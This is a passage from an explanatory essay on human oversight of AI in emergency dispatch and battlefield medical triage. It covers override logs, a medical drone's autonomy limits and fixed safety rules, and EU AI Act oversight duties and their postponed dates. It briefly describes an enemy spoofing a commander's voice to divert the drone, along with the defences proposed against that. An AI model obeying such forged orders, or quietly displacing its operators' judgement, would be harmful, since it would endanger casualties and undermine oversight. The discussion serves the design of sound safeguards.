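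A conference paper with the same main title, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), adds tiers of overrides, a log of disagreements and an audit trail. In the mayor's town, if a crew leader objected to L because the levee road was already under water, the log would show whether the mayor knew. The paper also proposes measuring how often people override the system. That number is hard to interpret alone, since a low rate could mean either that the system is very good or that commanders have stopped checking it. It becomes informative when an exercise includes known errors.

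In the British drone project that Lee and colleagues describe, AI models help a medic set priorities by processing the vital signs that the drone collects, but the medic keeps authority over triage categories, treatment and evacuation. Lee and colleagues limit the system to "Autonomy Level 3" and say that it must never carry out life-or-death clinical actions on its own. They also warn of "operator removal", in which automation gradually displaces human judgement without anyone deciding that it should.

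Within those limits, they want some rules to be fixed and others to adapt. A fixed rule might stop the drone if its confidence in detecting people falls below a threshold, while learned behaviour handles tasks such as choosing a route. They illustrate the need for fixed rules with warehouse robots that failed to detect workers in reflective vests and put speed before safety. A rule to slow down when detection was uncertain might have protected the workers.

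The drone also has to resist fake orders. An enemy could imitate a commander's voice and send the drone away from the worst injured, so Lee and colleagues propose checking senders' identities and setting casualty-priority rules that no instruction can override. These fixed rules conflict with their aim of letting clinicians adapt recommendations to what they find. The best solution may be to apply the rules to remote commands and let the medic beside the casualty depart from them.

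Leaving the final decision to the medic doesn't guarantee control here either. A medic under fire can't examine every casualty before choosing where to run, and the drone's data may be the only information available. Lee and colleagues recognised the danger of relying too much on the drone but had not yet begun testing it, so nobody knows how often medics would notice a wrong reading.

### What the EU AI Act requires

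Civilian emergency services in the European Union will have legal duties on human oversight. The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, as well as dispatch and triage systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine the data for bias, document how the system works, and make sure it keeps logs. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

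The emergency service that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. If a decision based on the system's output seriously affects someone's health, safety or rights, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role. A hospital would find it hard to give that explanation if it used the opaque kind of system that Danaher thinks may sometimes be preferable.

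These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency dispatch and triage. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which can include medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a battlefield drone.

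The Act doesn't require a person to approve every dispatch, which is sensible because such approval may achieve little. But it doesn't specify how long a dispatcher needs to review a recommendation, or how many wrong recommendations a competent overseer should catch. Emergency services can start measuring both in exercises now, before December 2027.
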